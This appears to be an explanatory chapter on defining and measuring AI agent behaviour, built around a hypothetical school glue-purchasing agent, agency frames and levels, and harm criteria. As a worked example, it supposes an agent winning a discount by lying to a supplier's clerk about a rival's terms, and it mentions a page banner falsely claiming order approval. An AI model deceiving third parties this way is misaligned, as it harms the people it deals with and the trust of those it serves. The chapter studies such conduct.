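# How to define and measure the behaviour of AI agents in social settings

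## What it means for an AI agent to behave

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action, and acts on those surroundings to complete a task. Most agents today are built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions, write code or draft a plan. A language model only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when other software turns that text into actions, such as a web search, an email or a payment, and returns the results to the model.

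The study of how AI agents behave is a young field that borrows from psychology, economics and ethology, the branch of biology that studies how animals behave in their surroundings. It exists because agents have begun to deal with people who cannot inspect their code. Shopping is an everyday example. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that OpenAI had just launched a "Wallet" that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets. Although 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Their caution may be justified. When the card company Visa sent 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

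### One purchase, step by step

A hypothetical primary school uses an agent to buy its supplies. The agent works in a standard way. In late August the office manager types a request for sixty glue sticks, at a total of no more than £40 including delivery, to arrive by 2 September. The agent has a web browser, an email account, a file of notes from earlier orders and a payment card.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes such a system as working in a loop of perception, reasoning and action. Perception here means whatever input reaches the model. At the start, the model receives the manager's request, standing instructions ("use the two approved suppliers"), a note from the memory file ("Supplier B delivered four days late in March") and a screenshot of Supplier A's search page. A product below the bottom edge of that screenshot cannot affect the decision until the agent scrolls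 down.

In the reasoning step, the model writes intermediate text to compare options and plan. Here it works out that five packs of twelve from Supplier A cost £36 at £7.20 each, and that delivery at £4.95 brings the total to £40.95, which is 95 pence too much. Three packs of twenty from Supplier B cost £34.50 at £11.50 each, with free delivery, but there is also the note about March to consider.

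The model then acts by issuing a command. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, lists the available commands: clicking, scrolling, typing, dragging, pressing keys, waiting, and requesting a new screenshot. Other software carries out the command and sends back a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model stops issuing commands.

The agent can change its plan because of what the new picture shows. It puts three packs from Supplier B in the basket, and the basket page now gives a delivery date of "1–3 September", which might be a day late, so the agent emails the supplier. A clerk replies that guaranteed delivery on the 1st costs £3 extra, for a total of £37.50, and the agent accepts. Before paying, it stops and asks the manager to approve. OpenAI's guide lists financial transactions among the actions that always need the user's confirmation at that moment. It also advises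 developers to count only the user's own instructions as permission, so the agent should not treat a banner on the supplier's page saying "order approved, continue to payment" as approval. The manager approves, and the agent pays and adds a line to its notes: "Supplier B: ask for a guaranteed date, £3." That line will change how the agent starts next term's order.

Four terms describe what has just happened. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that it can observe or affect, which here includes the suppliers' websites, the clerk, the manager and any other agents that happen to be shopping for glue. The *scaffold* is the software around the language model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a loop in which to act; developers often call it a harness. (Researchers disagree about where the agent ends and the environment begins, and the memory file is one of the awkward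 cases.)

The *trajectory* is the record of one run, with observations, actions and their results in order. It can be written as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The *policy* is the rule that links what the agent has observed to what it does next. It is usually probabilistic, and π(a | h) is the probability of action a after the history h. Faced with that uncertain delivery date, the school's agent might have a 70% chance of emailing the supplier, a 20% chance of asking the manager and a 10% chance of paying regardless. These probabilities result from the model and the scaffold together, and an observer can only estimate them by setting up the same situation many times and counting how often the agent takes each action. A single trajectory is one draw from the policy, so one good or alarming purchase is weak evidence about how an agent generally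 acts.

### A definition of agent behaviour

*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) defines agent behaviour as "the set of context-sensitive, goal-directed actions" that an agent system produces as it perceives, reasons about and acts on an environment. The actions must also unfold over time, adapt to feedback and affect the human social systems in which the agent operates.

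Behaviour is context-sensitive when it depends on the situation. A standing order that sends the same request to the same supplier every August would get the school its glue, but it isn't context-sensitive, because it stays the same when another supplier is cheaper or a delivery is late. Behaviour is goal-directed when the agent's actions are steps towards an end. Opening the basket, writing to the clerk and asking the manager for approval seem unrelated until one knows that the agent has an order to complete. Establishing that an agent has a goal, and how strongly it pursues it, is a separate and difficult problem.

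The requirement that actions unfold over time means that each step depends on earlier ones. The email to the clerk, for example, makes sense only after the basket page. The agent adapts to feedback both within the run, when the clerk's reply settles the delivery date, and between runs, through the new line in the notes. Its actions also have consequences. The school spends public money, Supplier A loses a sale, the clerk spends ten minutes on an email, and the order affects whether a class has glue on the first day of term.

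Zhang, Zhang and Sun derive three properties of agent behaviour from this definition. It is *interactive*, meaning that the agent and the people and institutions around it influence each other. It is *consequential*, and they stress that its effects accumulate. One lost order means little to Supplier A, but if four hundred schools use the same agent and it favours free delivery every time, small suppliers who charge for postage may go out of business. Finally, it is *attributable*, meaning that one can in principle trace it to the mechanisms that generate it, even if those are only partly observable. They call attributability a theoretical commitment, one that behavioural science has long made about people. This description is fair, because attributability is an assumption that makes the research worth doing, and no experiment in the paper establishes it. If the school's agent keeps avoiding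 Supplier A, they assume that something explains this. They sort the possible explanations into two layers, the model's computational foundations and the roles, goals and rules around it.

If a researcher gives a bare language model the two glue offers and asks which it would take, the reply is evidence about the model. Under Zhang, Zhang and Sun's definition, it counts as agent behaviour only when it forms part of an unfolding task, an interaction or a setting with consequences. The distinction matters in practice because the reply doesn't show what would happen if the basket page changed the delivery date or a clerk made a counter-offer. By this standard, most familiar tests of language models, such as exam questions, personality questionnaires and one-off moral dilemmas, study models rather than agents. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish behavioural systems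 from what they call static ones, such as image classifiers, spam filters and credit-risk models, which map an input to an output in one step and leave a person to decide what to do about it.

A single reply in an emergency ward is a borderline case. It surely occurs in a setting with consequences, but Zhang, Zhang and Sun also say that the criterion is the structure of action over time and in relation to others, and one reply has little of that structure.

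The clause about consequences for human social systems causes more trouble, as an experiment at MIT shows. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of an agent, each alone, on a simulated island for thirty hours. Each had a body, some cubes, a rock, a ring and a memory in text files, but no assigned task, internet connection or human company. The agents climbed hills, stacked towers, laid out patterns on the ground and set up a form of bowling. None of this affected a human social system, so on a strict reading of the definition it was not agent behaviour. Yet it plainly fits the definition that Cherep and colleagues use, which is patterns of action that arise from the interaction between an agent and its environment. The strict reading would also exclude what agents do in a laboratory shop that uses pretend money. It seems best to use the clause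 to decide which behaviour most deserves study, and the rest of the definition to decide what counts as behaviour.

### Behaviour and minds

In this definition, perception is the arrival of information, reasoning is the computation that selects among options, and a goal is whatever end the actions regularly serve. These words come from everyday talk about people, but here they don't imply that an agent has experiences or desires. Zhang, Zhang and Sun describe an agent's training objectives as a computational analogue of motivation that assumes no human psychological needs. Cloos and colleagues take the same approach to play. They look for signs that an observer can check, such as self-made rules and repetition with variation, and leave open whether the machine enjoys itself. People who disagree about whether agents could be conscious can therefore still agree on every line of a trajectory.

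Unlike animals, agents write about what they are doing, in English. Cloos and colleagues treat this writing as part of the behaviour and also check it against the recorded states of the world. Eight of the thirteen agents noted in their memory files that they had climbed the Spire, the island's highest point, and the position records confirm that they had. One agent never noted the jumping technique that the other twelve had recorded, and it never stepped onto a raised platform. These checks are necessary because, as Cherep and colleagues point out, a model's plausible explanation of its output may not reflect what produced it. If the school's agent writes "chose the cheapest supplier", a researcher would compare that statement with the prices in the trajectory.

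Cherep and colleagues also recall two cautions from research on animals. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan held that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. The primatologist Frans de Waal warned against the opposite mistake of concluding that an animal lacks an ability because a test did not detect it. Both cautions apply unchanged to AI agents.

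### From machine behaviour to AI agents

Before artificial intelligence had a name, researchers studied purpose and feedback in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in systems with feedback. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, recount that its first wave of influence on the social sciences centred on the ten Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953, and that sociologists and anthropologists came to the second to discuss goal-directed mechanisms in society. The modern programme began when Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, called for a field that would study intelligent machines as a new class of actors with their own behaviour patterns and ecology. They complained that the people studying these machines were mostly those who had built them. Engineers tend to check whether a system does its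 intended job and rarely have training in behavioural experiments, while most behavioural scientists cannot judge the engineering.

To organise the field, Rahwan and colleagues borrowed four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology. Tinbergen held that a full explanation of an animal behaviour covers its mechanism, development, function and evolution. A bird sings partly because of what it learned when young and partly because of the history of its species. All four questions also apply to the school's agent, and they lead to quite different investigations.

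Suppose the agent nearly always buys from the supplier listed first in the search results. Explaining the mechanism means identifying what triggers and produces this behaviour in the moment. Perhaps each screenshot shows only four products, and the model compares only those four. Rahwan and colleagues argue that a mechanism depends on the surroundings as well as the algorithm. For example, how a driverless car changes lanes depends partly on its driving policy and partly on the accuracy of its cameras and steering.

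Development is about how this agent came to act this way. Engineers may have built the habit in, training examples may have encouraged it, or the agent may have picked it up from experience. Rahwan and colleagues describe a trading program that learns peculiar short-term strategies from its own past trades and the market's response. A line in the school agent's notes, such as "first result was fine last time", could have a similar effect on a small scale.

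The function of an animal's behaviour is what it contributes to survival and reproduction, while the function of a machine's behaviour is what it does for the people who decide whether the machine stays in use. Schools may prefer an agent that finishes quickly and rarely interrupts anyone, which would give the companies that sell agents a reason to build ones that ask few questions, even when a question would prevent a bad purchase. Many of the agents in Visa's test failed in this way. Wahba reports that some did not check whether the television had to suit someone who plays games. Nobody has shown that commercial pressure caused these failures, but Tinbergen's question about function raises that possibility, which reading the code probably would not.

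Evolution covers the longer history behind present behaviour. The school's agent moves a virtual mouse around web pages because the web was designed for people, and it may favour the top result because web designers have long put the best offers there. Inheritance is much looser among machines than among animals. Companies copy one another's code, except where patents or privacy laws prevent it, and a designer with an objective directs the whole process. Rahwan and colleagues note that a software update can spread one "mutation" in a driverless car's behaviour to millions of other cars. An update to the language model could likewise change, overnight, how every school's agent shops.

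The 2019 article also distinguished three scales: a single machine (one school's agent), a collection of machines (forty agents competing for the last boxes of glue), and a mixed system of machines and people (an agent corresponding with a clerk). Results at one scale may not carry over to another. Rahwan and colleagues used "AI agents" for both simple and complex algorithms, including credit scoring, so the 2026 definition is much narrower. The article is still the usual starting point, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) opens its chapter on behaviour with it.

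Language models made the programme concrete. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a discipline with three activities: observing agents systematically, intervening to test hypotheses, and using theory to interpret the results. In the school's case, a researcher might follow the agent through fifty orders and notice that it hardly ever uses Supplier B. The researcher could guess that the old note about a late delivery is responsible, delete the note, and run the orders again to see whether the pattern goes away. Either result would bear on a more general question, such as how much weight agents give to one bad experience.

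Their central comparison is that "the model is to behavior what the brain is to action", meaning that the model makes behaviour possible but does not determine it. They sort the influences on a single agent into its built-in attributes, the constraints of its environment and the feedback it receives. They also treat the usual aims of responsible AI, such as fairness, safety and privacy, as properties of what agents do over time. On this view, checking whether the school's agent is fair would mean looking at which suppliers received orders over a whole year.

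The survey supporting this programme is weaker than the programme itself. Much of its evidence comes from GPT-4-generation models, which are now well out of date, and some consists of answers to isolated questions, such as how typical a description is of a mystery novel. Zhang, Zhang and Sun would classify those answers as the behaviour of models rather than agents. Under the stricter definition, the field has less evidence than its reading lists suggest.

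### What behaviour adds to internals and success rates

There are two older ways to study an AI system. Interpretability researchers look for the internal components that produce a model's outputs. Benchmark designers set tasks and count how many the system completes.

Access is one obstacle to the first approach. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a framework paper from Stanford, argues that because code and training processes are complex and often proprietary, it makes sense to judge an AI by its behaviour and to ask what objective it is implicitly trying to achieve. The school will never see the inside of the model it relies on. Full access would not be enough either. Rahwan and colleagues observed that even when source code is available, it can have too little predictive power, because machines do new things when they interact with the world and one another.

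In the island experiment, all thirteen agents ran on the same model and began in the same state, but they developed different habits and skills. When Cloos and colleagues deleted the entries about a technique from an agent's memory file, performance fell on the task that needed that technique. The skill depended on the file, so even the most thorough study of the model alone would not have revealed which agents had it. Cherep and colleagues regard behavioural studies and interpretability as complementary. Interpretability can support strong claims about causes inside a system, but it is hard to derive from them a description of behaviour that holds across different shops and tasks. A behavioural study can find the pattern first, and researchers can then use interpretability to look for how the model implements it.

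Success rates have a different limitation, which is that they don't show how an agent got its result. A second agent might buy the same sixty glue sticks for the same £37.50, with delivery on the same day, but get the guaranteed date for £3 by falsely telling the clerk that Supplier A had offered free next-day delivery. The two agents would score the same on any measure of the outcome. Cherep and colleagues open their paper with a human version of the case, in which two negotiators win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Behavioural scientists call reaching the same end point by different routes equifinality. The lie matters to the clerk immediately, and it will matter to the school when the supplier finds out or when the agent tries the same thing on a parent.

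A success rate can also hide the reasons for failure. The 57% in Visa's test would be the same whether the agents had misread prices, run out of time or neglected to ask what the shopper needed, and each of those faults needs a different fix. Cherep and colleagues still consider such scores effective when they identify the property of interest. A score can do that for the price of glue, but someone has to read the emails to judge honesty towards the clerk.

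## Deciding what counts as the agent

Researchers need to decide what "the agent" refers to before they can judge whether the school's agent was honest with the clerk. Suppose an email contains a false claim about a rival supplier's delivery terms. The language model wrote the claim, but the scaffold may have included instructions to bargain hard, and a company chose to sell the model and scaffold together. The findings from the same trajectory can differ depending on which of these a researcher calls the agent.

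### Four conditions of agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complained in *Defining Agency* (2009) that most definitions of an agent rely on words, such as "action" and "goal", that themselves need defining. They reduced the everyday idea to a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment, and drew three conditions from it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) recasts these as four conditions, all of which a system must meet to be an agent. It must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. It must be the source of its own actions, like a bird flapping its wings and unlike a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. It must have a goal, or at least a norm that regulates its dealings with the environment. And it must adapt its actions to what it senses, in pursuit of that goal.

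The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a thermostat and a rock rolling down a hill as test cases. The thermostat seems to qualify as an agent because it is a distinct box on a wall, switches the heating on and off, has a target temperature, and responds to the room. The rock has a clear edge but seems to meet none of the other criteria. Abel and colleagues argue that both verdicts depend partly on choices the observer has already made. Together, these choices form what they call a *reference frame*, which fixes where the boundary runs, which causes to consider when looking for the source of an action, what makes the pursuit of a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

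### What each condition depends on

The boundary is the easiest case. One could draw it around the thermostat's box, around the box and the heater, or around both and the person who sets the dial. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which counts as part of the person for some activities and part of the surroundings for others. They also cite Nan Jiang's point that the optimal policy of a learning program containing a neural network can change with where the boundary is drawn. The boundary might include the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The same issue arises with a language model, which computes probabilities for the next word before a separate step usually picks one at random. The model is in principle a fixed function if the boundary excludes that step, but the agent's behaviour varies from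 run to run if the boundary includes it.

To find the source of an action, Abel and colleagues use a formal test from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Trying to go right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and trying to go left does so with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start trying to go left. That switch identifies the mouse's choice as a decision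 and getting the cheese as its goal. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The answer depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues point out. Their procedure labels the mouse's final position as its goal if the model omits the cheese, and as its decision if the model omits the mouse's choice. Whether the thermostat is an agent also depends on what the model includes. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat on the wall would carry on as before, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

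Goals are harder to identify, because anything that produces outputs can be described as pursuing one. A broken thermostat stuck at 20° can be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. Abel and colleagues suggest that a rock might have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The same problem arises mathematically in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers observe behaviour and try to infer the reward function behind it, meaning the rule that scores each outcome. If the rule scores every outcome zero, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. This reward function therefore fits any behaviour, and passive observation can never rule it out. Researchers have to add a principle that favours some explanations over others, such as a preference for simple ones. Any numerical measure of goal pursuit has to include a choice of this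 kind.

Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so it is more useful to ask what a system adapts to. When the school's agent saw a delivery date of "1–3 September", it emailed the supplier instead of paying. This counts as adaptation if any change of output in response to new input does, but not if the agent's policy has to change, since the agent may have had the same policy all along and only met a situation where that policy favours sending an email. The line it later added to its notes is a better candidate for adaptation, provided the notes are part of the agent.

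### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary, but that doesn't mean a researcher can get any answer they like. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, whether the mouse changes direction is a matter of fact. Similarly, a train passenger's speed can be zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and either is useful as long as someone states what it is relative to.

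Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another with a formula, but Abel and colleagues give no conversion rule for their frames. They don't define a frame mathematically, and they call their argument purely philosophical. Two laboratories that draw the boundary differently therefore can't convert their results, so one of them has to run the test again.

Their four claims also differ in strength. They hold that nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries, but about the source of action they claim only that two plausible sets of variables lead to opposite verdicts in some cases. Other systems may therefore get the same verdict under every sensible frame, and a finding that holds under several frames deserves more confidence than one that appears under a single frame. Some frames are plainly worse than others. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables they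 know how to measure and change. The rock's supposed wish to convince observers fails that standard because no experiment could count against it.

A deeper objection, made by Barandiaran and colleagues in the 2009 paper that set out the four conditions, is that an agent must define its own boundary, as a living cell does by building and repairing its membrane. An observer can call a desk, a lamp and a pen a "workplace", but nothing in the objects holds them together. If agents also needed an observer to mark them off, that observer would be an agent in need of another observer, and so on without end. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make a related point about goals in *A Matter of Time*. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state. If any preferred state an observer can identify is enough for agency, the word no longer separates a system with its own norms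 from one that serves somebody else's purpose. They consider even the 2009 account too permissive.

The regress has some force as an argument about what agency ultimately is. It matters less for measurement, because an observer can draw a line around a scaffold without first explaining what makes a human being an individual. The complaint about goals is more useful, because it shows that a frame should record where an agent's goals came from. The school's agent serves a goal that the manager supplied, and a researcher who writes "the agent wants cheap glue" should say so.

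Dennett's own answer was that it is right to treat a system as an agent when doing so helps predict it. One can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by attributing beliefs and desires to it and working out what it would then do. He called the last the *intentional stance*. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could turn it into a rule for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power. Physics is enough to predict the rock. The thermostat's design is enough to predict when the heating will come on, so talk of what it wants adds almost nothing. The manager can't compute what billions of model parameters will do, but she can predict that the school's agent would refuse guaranteed delivery at £6, because the total would come to £40.50 and it is trying to stay under £40.

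But predicting what a system does in ordinary conditions is too easy a test. "It is trying to block the pipe" predicts the rock's behaviour well until someone widens the pipe. Kenton and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier formal version of the intentional stance, which considered only what a system actually does. Attributing goals to a system is most useful when it predicts what happens after a change that the observer has not yet seen. It should also predict better than a plainer description, such as "the agent always picks the cheapest offer". Usefulness still depends on who is predicting. An engineer with full access to the scaffold might find the plainer description sufficient where the manager does not.

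### The objection that language models are not agents

Some social scientists think it is a mistake to describe AI models as agents at all. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with print, library catalogues, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that other people have gathered. A market price compresses many facts about production into one number, and a language model similarly compresses a large body of human text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants. People see a character instead because stories have always passed on information through invented characters. Farrell and colleagues argue that real intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their models of it and design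 new goals. They accept that other or future systems might do this, but say that making large models larger will not achieve it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. It adds that language models are not optimisers. An optimiser adjusts a model's parameters during training, but that doesn't make the finished model one.

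Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar conclusion by applying the 2009 conditions to language models. They argue that a model lacks individuality because it does not produce or maintain itself, that it generates no norms or goals of its own, and that it is at best partly the source of its interactions because it responds only when prompted. They call it a "library-that-talks". They also concede that language models easily count as agents on a computational view of the mind, which treats thinking as drawing inferences from representations of the world. Whether a language model counts as an agent therefore depends on the theory one adopts, much as Abel and colleagues would expect.

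These arguments are strongest against a bare model. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves note that engineers add memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other agents to work with. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. With these additions, the system no longer needs a person to prompt each step. The school's agent revised its plan when the clerk replied, which no library catalogue does. This seems to meet most of Farrell and colleagues' requirements, at least in the thin sense of perceiving and revising that applies to trajectories. It is less clear whether agents design new goals. The glue was the manager's idea, but the island agents at MIT had no assigned task and still invented games. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that those agents had nothing at stake comparable to a cell's survival. That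 is a real difference between agents and organisms, but researchers can still measure what the agents do.

The point about optimisers doesn't settle the question either. Kenton and colleagues test whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. They expect most trained systems to fail once training has ended and the policy is frozen. But a language model can read about a change while it works. If Supplier B's page announced that "guaranteed" orders now arrive later than ordinary ones, a researcher could see whether the school's agent still paid the extra £3.

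Both descriptions can be useful. Economists treat a company as a single actor when they study competition and as a web of contracts when they study its management. The social-technology view suits questions such as whether every school's letters will begin to sound alike. Treating the system as an agent seems better for predicting the next email to the clerk.

### From definitions to degrees

Computer scientists have mostly defined agents less strictly than philosophers have. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from the field, and three of them show the range. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent anything that "can be viewed as" sensing its surroundings and acting on them. A thermostat easily qualifies, and the words "can be viewed as" already give the observer a role. Stan Franklin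 and Art Graesser (1997) added that an autonomous agent keeps acting over time, follows "its own agenda", and influences what it will sense later. A thermostat does influence what it will sense, but whether it has its own agenda is doubtful. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues (2023) reserved the term "agentic" for systems whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. This definition excludes the thermostat but includes the school's agent, because nobody told the agent to write to the clerk.

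Singapore's framework of January 2026, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. It lists common features instead: some independent planning and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal that the user defines. In Franklin and Graesser's definition, by contrast, the agent pursues its "own agenda".

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction. *Efficacy* is the power to affect an environment, and it combines how much the agent can change with how consequential the environment is. Environments can be simulated, mediated (the agent has effects only through people) or physical. *Goal complexity* is how far the agent can break a goal into parts and balance them. *Generality* is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

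| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the person in charge dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task |
| 1 | One automated task | Constrained effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Several tasks, with a person ready to take over | Constrained effects through people, or intermediate effects in a simulation | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks |
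| 3 | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | Constrained physical effects, intermediate effects through people, or full control of a simulation | Subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several different kinds of task |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Intermediate physical effects, or comprehensive effects through people | Many subgoals to balance and sequence | Most human cognitive tasks |
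| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Comprehensive physical effects | Unbounded goals of its own making | All human cognitive tasks |

The four levels together make up an agent's profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, scores 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality when it has tools such as a web browser. A Waymo driverless car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2 in the same order. The car is more autonomous and has more physical effect, but it can only drive, so it makes little sense to ask which is "more of an agent".

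The levels are judgements, so assessors could reasonably disagree about them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 3 for goal complexity, which they define as breaking a complex goal into subgoals, but they remark that it lacked the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex goals. The school's agent is hard to place on efficacy. It spends real money without a person carrying out the payment, so its environment is neither simulated nor fully mediated, but a bank balance isn't a physical object either. By analogy with Claude, it probably belongs at level 3. Its autonomy is also 3, because the manager must approve each payment. If the school removed that step, autonomy would arguably rise to 4 without any change to the model. A profile therefore describes a model in a particular deployment, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing it regularly.

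### A frame for the school's agent

For the purchasing agent, a researcher could write the frame down before the first test run:

| Part of the frame | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, with the settings for random word choice |
| Scaffold | The standing instructions, the loop and the payment-approval step |
| Tools | Web browser, email account and payment card |
| Memory | The notes file, as it stood when the order began |
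| Who instructs it | The office manager; suppliers' pages and the clerk's emails are information only |
| Goal | Sixty glue sticks for at most £40 including delivery, by 2 September |
| Causes to consider | Prices, delivery dates, notes, instructions and the manager's approval |
| What counts as adaptation | A change of supplier, question or plan after new information, or a new note that alters a later order |

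In this frame, the boundary encloses the model, scaffold, tools and memory. The manager, the clerk and the websites are outside it.

Now suppose the note about a four-day delay in March is wrong, and the late supplier was really Supplier A. The agent rules out Supplier B because of the note, finds that Supplier A's glue comes to £40.95, and reports that nobody can fill the order within budget, so the class starts term without glue.

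In the written frame, the agent made the mistake. It kept a bad record, trusted it, and turned down an order that it could have completed for £37.50. If the boundary shrinks to the model alone, the notes file becomes part of the environment. An assessor might then give the model full marks, because it received a false statement and reasoned correctly from it. If the boundary grows to include the manager, who could have read and corrected the file, the school failed to buy glue. A still wider boundary includes the company that designs and updates the product, just as Kenton and colleagues' wider frame includes the thermostat's designers. An assessor would then look at whether the company changes the product when false notes start to cost schools money. Whichever frame is used, legal responsibility depends on contracts and law.

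Moving the boundary also changes what an experiment measures. Suppose a researcher deletes the false note and runs the order again. If the notes are outside the boundary, the experiment measures how sensitive the same agent is to a change in context. If they are inside, the researcher is comparing two versions of the agent. In the notation π(a | h), the note is then part of the policy π instead of the history h.

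Software updates raise the same problem over time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when an agent becomes a different agent but leave the question open. If the company replaces the language model but keeps the scaffold and the notes, a researcher who draws the boundary around the model will count two agents, while a researcher who identifies the agent by its role and notes will count one agent whose behaviour changed after the update.

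## Choosing properties that matter to people

After writing down a frame, a researcher could still measure thousands of things about the school's agent, such as how fast it scrolls or how often it thanks the clerk, but most of them affect nobody. A sensible way to choose is to start with something that might happen to people and work back to something the agent does.

An earlier worry was that an agent which favours free delivery could put small suppliers out of business. If, across many products and orders, the agent passes over suppliers that charge for postage even when their total price is lower, it has a *behavioural property*, meaning a regularity in how an agent acts across situations. The researcher can then measure how much more the agent will pay in total to get free delivery.

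Linking a property of an agent to a social effect requires evidence that the agent has the property and separate evidence that the property causes the effect. Tests of the agent can show that it favours free delivery, but showing that suppliers lose business as a result requires data about suppliers.

### Why agency matters for harm

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives an early account of how agents come to affect people. It treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. *Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without being told how. *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if it were pursuing a particular measurable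 objective. *Long-term planning* is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

All four play a part when the school's agent lies to the clerk about a rival's delivery terms. The manager never said how to get a guaranteed date, so the instructions didn't rule out lying. The agent has its own email account, so the lie reaches the clerk before anyone at the school reads it. Without the account, the lie would stay in a draft until the manager saw it. The £40 limit makes a discount useful, and the rest of the order then depends on the delivery date the agent secured by lying.

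Chan and colleagues argued that developers don't fully control what their systems do, but that people are still responsible for the results, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring. They were particularly concerned about harms that are slow, widespread and borne by people whom nobody had considered. Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, although no single recommendation looked important. They tried to anticipate harms from systems that were only beginning to reach the public, so their paper mostly gives reasons to look for effects rather than measurements of them.

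### Four criteria

A property is worth measuring if it affects people or institutions, success rates do not already reveal it, a researcher can observe or provoke it, and someone could act on the result. An agent's preference for free delivery meets all four criteria. It redirects public money, a count of completed orders does not reveal it, a researcher can provoke it by varying the postage, and the company could correct it.

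Many properties are not worth measuring separately, either because they matter little to people or because another measure already captures them. How often the agent thanks the clerk matters little. Overspending does matter, but the share of orders under £40 already reveals it. How an agent handles complaints is a better choice. Cherep and colleagues describe two customer-service agents, one that works through each complaint and one that offers a full refund at once. Satisfaction ratings would not distinguish them, but the shop has good reason to care which one it uses, because instant refunds may encourage opportunistic complaints.

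Whether the agent secretly resents the clerk is not a usable property, because it is unclear what action would count as evidence. Conduct that is merely rare, such as lying, can still be studied. The agent might have a reason to lie in only one order out of fifty, so setting up orders in which a lie would save money is quicker than waiting for them to occur.

Whether anyone can act on a result often depends on how specific it is. If the finding is that the agent misses delivery dates below the bottom edge of the screenshot, the developer knows what to fix and the manager knows what to check. Neither would know what to do if told only that the agent is unreliable. This criterion is the loosest of the four because a new law or product can make a useless finding useful, so it is better for ranking properties than for ruling them out.

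### Persuasion in the laboratory and in ordinary use

Some of the best evidence about how AI affects people concerns their opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

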